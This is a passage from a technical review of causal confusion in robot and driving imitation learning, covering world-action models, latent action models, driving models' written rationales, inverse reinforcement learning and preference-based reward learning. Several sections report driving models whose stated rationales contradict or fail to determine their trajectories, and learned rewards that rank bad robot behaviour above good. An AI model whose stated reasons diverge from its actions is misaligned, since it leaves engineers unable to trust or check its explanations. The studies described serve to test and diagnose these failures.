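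These results suggest that knowledge of dynamics transfers to new tasks. The action expert had not been trained on the withheld tasks, yet it could often find the movements that would produce the predicted video. But the model still needed information about what should happen, and an instruction alone was rarely enough. The action-free videos are demonstrations without the motor commands, but they still show which object to move and where to put it.

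The videos may also have let the policies ignore the instruction and rely on the scene, because nearly every scene outside LIBERO Goal has only one task and a model could learn from the videos what usually happens there. In LIBERO Goal, where the tasks share a scene, the explicit WAM's success rate rose from 10.0% without video to 57.6% with it, so the model probably did use the instruction to choose among the futures it had learned. Its success rate was much higher on the Spatial and Object suites, at about 95%.

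Action-free video doesn't always help this much. LingBot-VA, an explicit WAM that had also trained on large robot datasets, rose from 15% to 71% on LIBERO's withheld tasks. On the withheld tasks of RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, it rose only from 0% to 1.1%, while the explicit WAM from the matched comparison reached 47%.

None of these tests separates the demonstrator's goal from the method shown in the video. A test like the hardest one in *The Imitator Game* would come closer. In that test, a robot has to fill a cup from a tap after watching somebody use a teapot.

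### Predicting the future and following the view

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether predicting the future stops a policy from using shortcuts. They used the camera-angle design of Xing and colleagues. In training, the policy saw five LIBERO tasks only from the left and five others only from the right. The crossed test showed each task from the opposite side.

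Kim and colleagues train policies to predict the features that a pretrained video encoder, V-JEPA 2, would give to the next few frames, rather than the frames themselves. These features ordinarily include information about the camera angle, so a policy can predict them well while still using the angle to guess the task. The method, Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), tries to remove this information from the features before the policy predicts them.

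DILL trains two versions of the encoder on video clips that the researchers have altered, for example by changing the viewpoint, background or lighting. One version, the task encoder, learns to give the same clip similar features however it has been altered. Suppose $z_i$ describes one altered copy of clip $i$ and $z_i^+$ describes another. For a batch of $B$ clips, the loss is

$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B \log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\kappa)}{\sum_{k=1}^B\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\kappa)}$$

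where sim measures the similarity between two vectors and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. The loss is small when each copy resembles its partner more than it resembles other clips.

The other version, the domain encoder, learns to give similar features to different clips that share the same alteration. Another loss discourages correlation between the two sets of features. The policy then learns to predict the task features of future frames, while a further loss pushes its representation of the current frame away from the domain features.

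The table shows how the policy did with and without parts of this method.

| Training | Success in familiar tests | Success in crossed tests | Followed the camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Actions only, with altered clips added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicts ordinary future features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |

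Predicting ordinary future features barely reduced the shortcut. DILL almost eliminated it, but so did a version without future prediction. The improvement therefore came from removing the camera angle from the features. Future prediction seems to have helped the policy perform the tasks, since success in familiar tests was 16 points higher with it.

Tests on a real robot gave similar results. The training data paired instructions about red objects only with views from the left, and instructions about blue objects only with views from the right. When the researchers swapped the views, the policy trained on actions alone succeeded in 30% of trials and went for the wrong colour in 47%. DILL succeeded in 80%, and a version trained to predict features of the current frames instead of future ones succeeded in 83%. Neither ever went for the wrong colour. In other tasks, predicting the future raised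 average success under visual changes by about five points, which is small relative to the uncertainty in those averages.

Whoever builds the altered clips has to decide what the policy should ignore. Kim and colleagues included changes of viewpoint, the same cue that their tests then made misleading. They acknowledge that a background pattern can be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so removing it everywhere may discard something the demonstrator was responding to.

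DILL taught the policy to follow the instruction instead of the view, but it may also have replaced one narrow cue with another. When LIBERO-Plus reworded the instructions, the policy's success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9%, apparently because it could follow instructions only in familiar wording.

### Comparing WAMs with VLAs

A WAM differs from a VLA in both its pretraining and its training on demonstrations, so a higher score doesn't show which difference matters. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate their effects by changing what each policy had to predict while keeping its architecture and data the same. They used two policies: FastWAM, a latent WAM built on Wan2.2-5B, and ImageWAM, which starts from an image-editing model and learns to generate a single future image.

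| What the policy predicts besides actions | FastWAM on LIBERO-Plus | ImageWAM on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Future video or image | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| Features of the current frame | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Features of future frames | 55.6% | 80.0% |

In both cases, predicting the future helped even though the policy didn't use a predicted future when it acted. For FastWAM, predicting features of the current frame did not help, so the benefit seems to come from predicting the future and not just from having an extra task. Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their latent WAM had also learned to predict the future. They also found that a policy gains more if it can read its predictions while acting, especially on tasks it has only seen in video.

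The policies could benefit without generating images. Because the target was future features, Yu and colleagues could also give a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, the same kind of training. The policy built on it reached 81.1%, about the same as the one built on ImageWAM's backbone. Yu and colleagues caution that the two differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the result suggests that a policy can learn from predicting the future without starting from a video or image generator.

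Pretraining of some kind did help. The FastWAM version succeeded in over 97% of ordinary LIBERO trials with a pretrained backbone, compared with 84% or 71% with a randomly initialised one, depending on which features it had to predict. This is one of the few direct comparisons with and without pretraining, but it measures success on familiar tasks, not what the policy responded to.

Video pretraining can also introduce a weakness, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust-WAM*. Most video generators work with compressed frames that must record texture and lighting so that another network can reconstruct every pixel, and a policy that reads these frames can fail when either changes. To address this, they also train the action expert to predict a summary of each future frame produced by DINOv3, an image encoder less sensitive to such details. This raised FastWAM's success rate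 on LIBERO-Plus from 49.7% to 58.9%. But LIBERO-Plus mostly changes nuisances, so neither this result nor those of Yu and colleagues shows whether a policy would ignore a cue that had predicted the demonstrator's action.

### Mistaking the camera's movement for the person's

Ordinary video has no record of the motor commands behind what it shows. To learn from it anyway, some researchers train a latent action model, which guesses what action took place between two frames. An encoder looks at both frames and produces a short vector $z_t$, the latent action. A decoder then has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and $z_t$:

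$$z_t = \mu(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = D(o_t, z_t)$$

$z_t$ is meant to describe what the person did to change the scene between frames, but it can also encode camera movement and changes in the background, because these help the decoder reconstruct the second frame too. If a cook's head-mounted camera swings to the right whenever the cook reaches for the salt, the latent action for "reach for the salt" will probably include the swing. The misleading cue is then in the action that the imitator has to learn, rather than in its input as in the earlier examples of causal confusion.

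In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in DreamDojo, a robot world model trained on human video. They gave its latent action model the same frame twice. The latent action should have been near zero, but it was typically about half the size of an ordinary one. Shifting the image slightly, as if the camera had moved, had a similar effect. Latent actions also tended to be more similar for two different actions from the same video than for two examples of the same action from different videos.

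They then tested the world model after it had learned to take real robot commands. When they told the robot to stay still, the predicted robot kept moving. When they used commands from another video, the predicted movement didn't match that video's.

The proposed remedy, CD-LAM, changes how the latent action model learns. It gives errors in reconstructing the hands, robot and handled objects more weight than errors in the background. It also pushes clips with the same verb label, such as "pour" or "open", towards similar latent actions, and pushes the latent action for a repeated frame towards zero. With the larger of two world models, movement after a command to stay still fell from 9.4 pixels to 2.2. The error for recorded commands fell from 11.1 pixels to 7.7, but the error for commands from another video fell only from 24.8 to 21.1. Increasing DreamDojo's size alone had not consistently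 helped.

The latent actions least affected by camera shifts weren't always the most useful. When Wei and colleagues left out the part of the training that handles repeated frames and limits how much a latent action can contain, the model reacted about five times as strongly to camera shifts, but the resulting world model followed robot commands slightly better. Policies pretrained with CD-LAM did improve on LIBERO-Plus, from 75.7% to 78.3%. As with DILL, though, people had supplied part of the answer by deciding which kinds of things in the image should count more and by labelling the actions.

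### World models that have watched only experts

A world model could help an imitator infer a goal by predicting what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently. For this to work, its predictions must be accurate for actions the demonstrator didn't take. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot world models meet this requirement.

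Researchers trained six models on expert demonstrations and had them predict the results of 1,750 action sequences in 50 simulated tasks. Some sequences came from the experts. Others were slightly altered expert actions, expert actions started from a different scene, actions chosen by a trained policy, or other movements the robot could physically make. The researchers ran every sequence in the simulator to see what really happened, including when the robot failed.

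All six models did worse on actions that the experts hadn't taken. The error in the predicted movement of the robot's hands rose by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 cm, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the wrong videos looked plausible. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MiraBench, in which world models' predictions didn't account for changes that should have made the robot fail.

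Expert data might cause this because experts act predictably. If an expert always closes the gripper around the cup, the model can predict a successful grasp from the scene alone. The command then adds little information, just as an instruction adds little when the scene makes the task obvious. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors. For DreamDojo, the movement error fell from 2.1 to 1.5 cm.

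Chen and colleagues also trained their own model on pairs of sequences, A and B, that start from the same scene but use different actions. Besides predicting each future, the model learns to predict the difference between them. If $v^A$ and $v^B$ are its outputs and $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the real futures in compressed form, the extra loss is

$$\lVert (v^A - v^B) - (x^B - x^A)\rVert^2$$

The order is reversed on the right because the outputs point from the frames towards the noise. Whatever the two futures have in common cancels out, so this loss depends only on the effect of changing the action. It is a way of learning from interventions, and it requires recordings of what happens when somebody acts differently from the expert.

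### Planning towards a supplied goal

A world model can also control a robot without imitating anyone. A planner receives a picture of the desired result, considers many possible action sequences, and predicts where each would lead. If $\phi$ is an image encoder, $f$ the world model, $o$ the current image and $g$ the goal image, the planner looks for

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert f(\phi(o), a) - \phi(g)\rVert^2$$

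Unlike most clones, such a planner could search for another way to reach the goal when its usual one stopped working. For example, it could steer around a pedestrian when the road was too icy to brake in time. But its world model would have to predict how ice affects braking. A model trained only on drivers braking successfully on dry roads might predict that the brakes would work on ice too.

But the planner's user gives it a picture of the goal, whereas a WAM has to learn what should happen from instructions and demonstrations. Success at planning is therefore evidence that the world model and search work, but it doesn't show whether the system can tell what a demonstrator wanted.

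The goal image could come from a demonstration, such as its last frame, but this brings back the problem of the cup and the bowl. Suppose the last frame shows the cup at 50 cm along the counter and the bowl at 40 cm, while in the robot's kitchen the cup is at 20 cm and the bowl at 10 cm. If the encoder represents both positions equally, moving only the cup removes half of the squared distance to the goal. The planner can reduce the distance further by moving the bowl as well, even if the person never cared where it was.

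## Do the reasons a driving model states determine how it drives?

Most of the policies discussed so far output only actions, so researchers have to test them to find out what they respond to. Many recent driving models also write a rationale, a short text about what the car should do and why. They then output a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. If the rationale determined the trajectory, engineers could check the model's reasons by reading it. But a model might learn to write good explanations and plan good trajectories without either affecting the other.

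### Training on explanations

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, presents rationales as a remedy for imitation's weakness in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few demonstrations. The researchers found that the explanations in existing driving datasets were poor. Some only advised caution, some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and others mentioned events that hadn't happened yet, because the annotator had watched the whole clip.

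In NVIDIA's labelling procedure, Chain of Causation, an annotator starts from a moment about half a second before the driver changes speed or direction, watches the preceding two seconds, and lists whatever might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. The annotator watches the next six seconds only after noting these possible causes, then picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a sentence that links it to causes already noted. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the 700,000 clips in a similar way.

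The model that NVIDIA trained on these labels, also called Alpamayo-R1, has a vision-language backbone that writes the rationale $c$ and an action expert that generates the trajectory $a$ by flow matching. If $x$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, the model learns two distributions:

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c)$$

The second depends on $x$ as well as $c$, so the action expert can ignore the rationale and plan from the images. Training on the labels gives it some incentive to use the rationale, because the annotators knew what the driver did next. Suppose a driver could pass a stopped truck on either side. The images don't show which side the driver chose, but the rationale does, so using it lowers the training loss. On the road, the model has to write the rationale from what it can see, without an annotator's knowledge of what happens next.

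The table compares Alpamayo-R1 with a model that NVIDIA fine-tuned on the same clips without rationales. The first two rows give the average distance from the driver's real path over six seconds, counting only the closest of six sampled trajectories. The last two rows come from 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator.

| Measure | Trajectories only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
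| Error in difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Drove off the road | 17% | 11% |
| Close encounters with other traffic | 4% | 3% |

The improvement is larger in difficult scenes, as one would expect if reasoning helped. The result for close encounters is much weaker evidence, since 4% and 3% of 75 scenarios are about three and two scenarios. These are also the company's own results, mostly on its own data. And learning to write rationales might improve a model's features even if its trajectories didn't depend on what it wrote. Some world-action models benefit similarly from learning to predict frames that they don't generate while acting.

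Learning to write rationales didn't ensure that the model followed them. The researchers converted each trajectory into simple manoeuvres and checked whether these matched the rationale, which gave a consistency score of 0.62. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training favours those with the highest reward. When they rewarded only the quality of the rationale, as graded by another model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but consistency fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85 and left the grade at 4.5. Even a high consistency score doesn't show that the rationale influenced the trajectory, because the two can agree when both follow from the same images.

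### Revising a plan in words

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses language to correct a plan before the car carries it out. The model writes the plan as a timed list of manoeuvres, such as keeping speed and then turning left. It can then describe what would go wrong if the car followed it, revise the list, and output a trajectory. To create training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model and selected scenes where supplying the driver's real manoeuvres would have improved its trajectory. A larger vision-language model then explained why the driver's plan was better.

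The new model reduced the error of the closest trajectory by up to 17.6% and collisions by 20.5% compared with a model that outputs only trajectories. The researchers also tested several versions of the model, and these tests showed where the improvement came from.

| Version | Error, closest of six trajectories | Error, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan but doesn't reason about it | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
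| Same, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning in 15% of scenes | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning in every scene | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |
| Writes no plan, receives the driver's real one | 0.483 m | 0.997 m |

When the researchers switched the reasoning off, the model kept about two thirds of its improvement over the first version. Extra training on the selected scenes without explanations helped about as much. The reasoning itself slightly improved the closest of the six trajectories but made the average one worse, so it may have just made them more varied.

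Forcing the model to reason in every scene harmed its performance, and its revised plans matched the driver's actions less closely. The model may have learned to find fault whenever it reasons, because every explanation in its training data described a fault in the plan.

The last row is the best evidence in this study that written text can affect how the model drives. Supplying the driver's real manoeuvres nearly halved the error, so the trajectory must depend heavily on the written plan. But the plan contains only manoeuvres, not the reasons for them, and the results for the model's written reasoning are much weaker.

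### Driving without a rationale, or without cameras

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested what a rationale adds by training otherwise similar models with different information removed. They built the DriveMind dataset from about 50,000 moments of human driving. GPT-4.1 wrote a rationale for each moment, given a description of the scene and the path the driver then took. The trained models also received text giving the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal.

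The table gives planning scores out of 100 over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with what the driver did. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

| What the model uses | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| All information, with a rationale | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| All information, no rationale | 92.6 | 92.6 |
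| No rationale and no camera images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Rationale, but no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Rationale, but no past positions or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Rationale, but no motion or navigation data at all | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the rationale made almost no difference. Removing the motion and navigation data lowered scores by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test, mostly because of the missing motion data. Song and colleagues conclude that rationales are a by-product of training and that the models use the car's own motion as a shortcut for planning.

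The loss of motion data doesn't establish the second point, because a good driver also needs to know the car's speed. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres in three seconds at constant speed, but 21 if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A planner that can't distinguish 5 from 15 metres per second could be wrong by 15 metres either way, even if it interprets the road correctly.

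The model without cameras matched the model with them, even though it had no way to detect pedestrians or traffic lights. This is the copycat problem again, since a car's recent motion usually predicts what it will do next. If a model can score 92.5 without cameras, the score is a poor measure of whether a model responds to the scene, so it is unlikely to show whether a rationale about the scene helps. NVIDIA may have found a benefit partly because it measured error over six seconds and included a set of difficult scenes. In its own tests, the improvement was smaller over three seconds.

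Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of models they had already trained. In one test, they replaced the decision in the rationale with an incompatible one from another scene, then had the model generate a trajectory from there. The scores barely changed, at 92.4 and 92.2. If the model had followed the substituted decisions, it should have driven worse.

In another test, they told the model that the car was drifting sideways at a fraction $\delta$ of its forward speed $v$. If $p$ is the planned endpoint before this change and $\tilde p$ the endpoint after it, they measured the reaction over a planning horizon $T$ by

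$$\frac{\lVert p - \tilde p\rVert}{\delta\, v\, T}$$

A value of 1 means that the endpoint moved as far as the false drift would have carried the car. At 10 metres per second with $\delta = 0.1$, that is 3 metres in three seconds. The average value at this setting was 2.17, so the endpoint moved more than twice that far on average. GPT-4o, a general model that the researchers hadn't trained to drive, scored 1.35.

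The clearest result came from mirroring the car's past path, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre but still wrote a rationale that fitted the camera images. For example, it explained why it should go left and then planned to go right. The researchers found such a contradiction in every sample they inspected. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for accurate plans and correctly formatted rationales, but evidently hadn't connected the plans to the rationales.

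### Testing knowledge of causes

It would help to know whether a model has a reason before asking whether the model uses it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking models what is influencing the car and what would change if the scene were different. It divides what a model can see into three kinds. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and another car parked at the roadside.

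- The green light is *active*, because the car is proceeding on account of it.
- The pedestrian is *dormant*. They have no effect on the car now, but would if they stepped into the road.
- The parked car is a *distractor*, because it has no plausible way of affecting what the car is doing.

More formally, let $S(G)$ be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading in the scene $G$, and let $G^{-X}$ be the same scene with the object $X$ absent for the previous two seconds. Then

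$$X \text{ is active} \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

An inactive object is dormant if a single realistic change within half a second could make it active. Anything else is a distractor.

Nobody can rerun a recorded drive with the light removed, so the labels are judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a causal graph for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the graphs, usually because the model had wrongly listed something as a cause. The researchers then generated 7,285 questions. A later check of 365 of them found errors in about 0.8%.

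Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. The best of the ten driving models scored 69.3%, but four did worse than chance. On average, the driving models were better at recognising active objects than at rejecting distractors, whereas the three general models showed the opposite pattern. Driving models therefore seem more likely to treat conspicuous objects as causes.

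Chembu and colleagues also compared four driving models with general models built on the same backbone. The driving models scored between 2.3 and 33.7 points lower, with OpenREAD losing the least and Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, losing the most. The researchers attribute the largest losses to training that rewards reasoning for matching familiar trajectories, and the smallest to training that rewards correct answers independently of the driving. Rewarding reasoning for matching familiar trajectories might favour whatever text goes with the usual manoeuvre, whether or not it identifies the cause.

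This is plausible, but the researchers' strongest evidence is a nine-point difference between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA, another driving model with the same backbone. They attribute the difference entirely to rewards, although the two systems were developed separately and probably differ in other ways, such as their training data.

Some of the loss may also come from unreadable answers, which the benchmark counts as wrong, rather than from weaker causal knowledge. A model that guessed at random and gave an unreadable answer to one question in five would score 36.6%, almost the same as Alpamayo-1.5's 36.9%. However, other language models also rated Alpamayo-1.5's explanations well below those of Cosmos-Reason-2 (0.71 against 1.19 out of 2), so some of the loss is probably in causal knowledge.

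Models that answered more questions about causes correctly did not drive noticeably better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was only −0.1. If causal knowledge improved driving, we would expect a clearly negative correlation. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the causes any one model identifies affect how it drives.

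The researchers therefore asked for trajectories under imagined changes, such as the light turning red. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error in the original scenes, at 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres when the question changed the scene. Some models hardly altered their trajectories, and others swerved wildly or stopped whatever the question. The trajectories counted as correct were synthetic, though, and a model could depart from them and still respond sensibly. The changes were also described only in words, so a model that relied more on its cameras than on a sentence about a red light would do badly on this test but might be safer on the road.

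### Changing only the rationale

Chembu and colleagues also gave models contradictory rationales while keeping the scene the same. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't change, and neither did OpenREAD's when it was given the images. This shows that a rationale can have no effect on a model's trajectory, but they tested only one scene, so it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published a much larger test of this kind. They took the rationales that four driving models had written, edited them, and measured how far the trajectories moved. Because any change of wording might affect a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. If $d_T$ is the average distance between the original trajectory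 and the one after edit $T$, their measure is

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

The table gives this measure in metres, except in the last column, which shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Rationale deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
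| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Deleting the rationale affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. They seem to need some text in that position, but its content matters little. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the rationale had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but all three changes of meaning changed its trajectory. The images may already give this model most of the information in a true rationale, but a false rationale can still mislead it.

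Manalu and colleagues describe even Alpamayo-1.5's reaction as weak because it was at most a fifth of the reaction to blank cameras. That comparison is demanding, and a shift of 0.64 metres could still be important, because moving left instead of right around an obstacle within a lane may take less than a metre. But the measure covers only how far the trajectory moved, not whether the movement matched the edited rationale.

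The researchers also checked whether the models' trajectories matched their unedited rationales. When AutoVLA's rationale mentioned going left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The test may misjudge small manoeuvres, since a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend will still end up further right. But the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories were only 0.01 metres apart.

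AutoVLA's trajectories usually agree with its rationales but hardly depend on their content, perhaps because the model derives both from the driving instruction it receives. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories depend more on the rationale but often disagree with it. An engineer who checked only for agreement would trust AutoVLA's explanations more, even though they affect its driving less.

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same architecture, and according to Manalu and colleagues, the versions they tested differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a trajectory depend more on the rationale. But Alpamayo-1.5 also lost the most causal knowledge in Chembu and colleagues' comparison. The same training may have made the rationales less reliable, but Chembu and colleagues didn't test Alpamayo-R1, so we can't tell when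 the loss occurred.

### Missing, unused and unstated reasons

Suppose a model imitates a driver who brakes for a pedestrian, but the model's stated rationale doesn't determine how it drives. The model may lack the driver's reason, may have it without using it, or may use it without stating it. In the last case, the trajectory might respond to the pedestrian in the images while the rationale mentions only a traffic light. Two tests help distinguish these cases.

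| Possibility | Answers to questions about the pedestrian | Trajectory if the pedestrian disappears from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the reason | Wrong | Unchanged |
| Has it but doesn't use it | Right | Unchanged |
| Uses it without stating it | Right or wrong | Changes |

Editing the rationale instead tests whether the reason affects the trajectory through the words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, recommends deleting an important object from the rationale and checking that the trajectory changes. But if the deleted object is a pedestrian who is still visible in the road, a good driving model should brake anyway. An unchanged trajectory could therefore come from a model that ignores pedestrians or from one that responds to them directly.

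With DriveMind's mirrored histories, the model's rationale fitted the scene but its plan followed the false history, which is a fairly clear case of a model having a reason without using it. The low scores on CausalDriveBench suggest that some models lack the reason. But a low-scoring model may have kept the relevant features and lost only the ability to answer questions. Probing its internal representation could reveal this.

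Manalu and colleagues came closest to testing for unstated reasons. They used an image editor to remove the object that a model's rationale had cited, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across three models. The new rationales consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, so they do depend on the images. Sometimes, though the researchers don't report how often, the new rationale called for a different manoeuvre but the trajectory stayed about the same. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's rationale changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, but the planned path changed little. To discover a cause that the model used but didn't mention, they would also have had to remove objects that the rationale didn't cite.

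The same distinctions apply to robot arms that reason in words. The arm that Yin and colleagues trained on long videos receives its history only through its representation of a sentence about the current step, so it is less able to bypass the words than a car whose action expert also sees the images. Editing that sentence without changing the video would show how much the arm relies on it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) strengthens the influence of instructions by amplifying the difference that language makes to a robot's action. Engineers could try the same with rationales, but this would help only if the rationales were right.

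Even if a model's stated reasons fully determined how it drove, they might still not be the demonstrator's reasons. NVIDIA's annotators and GPT-5 inferred the reasons from the video, without asking the drivers why they had slowed down or changed lanes. The annotators were instructed to prefer the most immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it. A model that learned these labels perfectly and always acted on them would drive for the reasons that the annotators or GPT-5 had attributed to the drivers.

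## Can a language model's knowledge of people reveal what the demonstrator wanted?

NVIDIA's annotators relied on judgement to infer drivers' reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to make this kind of inference systematic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function, which scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL reverses this by searching for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A robot that recovered the demonstrator's reward function could find its own way to achieve the same goal, for example by steering around a pedestrian when the brakes don't work.

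### Many goals fit the same behaviour

More than one reward function always fits a demonstrator's behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same. More observation removes some of it. If a bowl has always stood beside the cup, for example, moving the bowl can show which of the two the demonstrator cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a third kind that may remain however many situations we observe. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer knows neither.

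Armstrong and Mindermann represent the way a person pursues a goal as a planner, $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. An observer who knows the policy needs to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and return $\pi$ regardless. There is also always a pair with exactly the opposite goal. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

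$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a driver wants to protect a pedestrian and always chooses the best action for doing so. A second driver wants to hit the pedestrian but always chooses the worst action for doing so.

| Situation | Action | Reward for protecting the pedestrian | Reward for hitting the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Brake | 1 | −1 |
| Dry road | Drive on | −1 | 1 |
| Ice | Brake | −1 | 1 |
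| Ice | Steer away | 1 | −1 |

The first driver picks the action with the highest number in the third column, and the second picks the one with the lowest number in the fourth. Both brake on the dry road and steer away on ice. Changing the situation so that the usual method fails is a good test of whether a policy pursues a goal, but identifying the goal requires assuming that the driver is at least roughly rational.

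Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second driver, absurd as he sounds. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and turning the first driver into the second takes little more than two minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are useless in another way. One gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, which is close to the objective of behavioural cloning. A realistic explanation would probably be longer, since it would have to include people's biases and how strong each one is.

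The argument that realistic explanations are complex is informal, and the result depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them, and the result doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that nobody could derive from behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly.

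Assuming that people are rational rules out the second driver, but it doesn't settle every case. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Calling is rational in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

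### Rewards that pass the test and miss the goal

Instead of giving demonstrations, a person can watch pairs of recordings and say which of each pair is better. This provides direct evidence of what the person wants, so one might expect a robot to learn the goal more reliably. The usual method trains a reward function $r$ to predict the person's choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of two recordings, the model assumes that the person prefers B with probability

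$$\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

A recording with one more unit of reward than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this method on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known reward function and trained a small network to predict them. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

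| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted the comparisons very well, but the policies trained on them were bad. The learned rewards scored these policies higher than good ones, so poor policy training doesn't explain the result. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and −27 under the true reward, while the good policy scored 124 and 129.

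The feeding robot had learned to move the spoon towards the patient's mouth and sometimes past it, behind the head. In almost every recording the spoon stayed in front of the mouth, where 10 cm away was better than 30 cm, and 0 cm was better than 10 cm. If distances behind the mouth are counted as negative, a reward that rises as the distance falls fits these comparisons, but it also ranks −10 cm above 0 cm. This reward depended on the right cause, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, but still had the wrong goal. Removing irrelevant variables from the input helped in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to spin its arm, but not in the feeding task.

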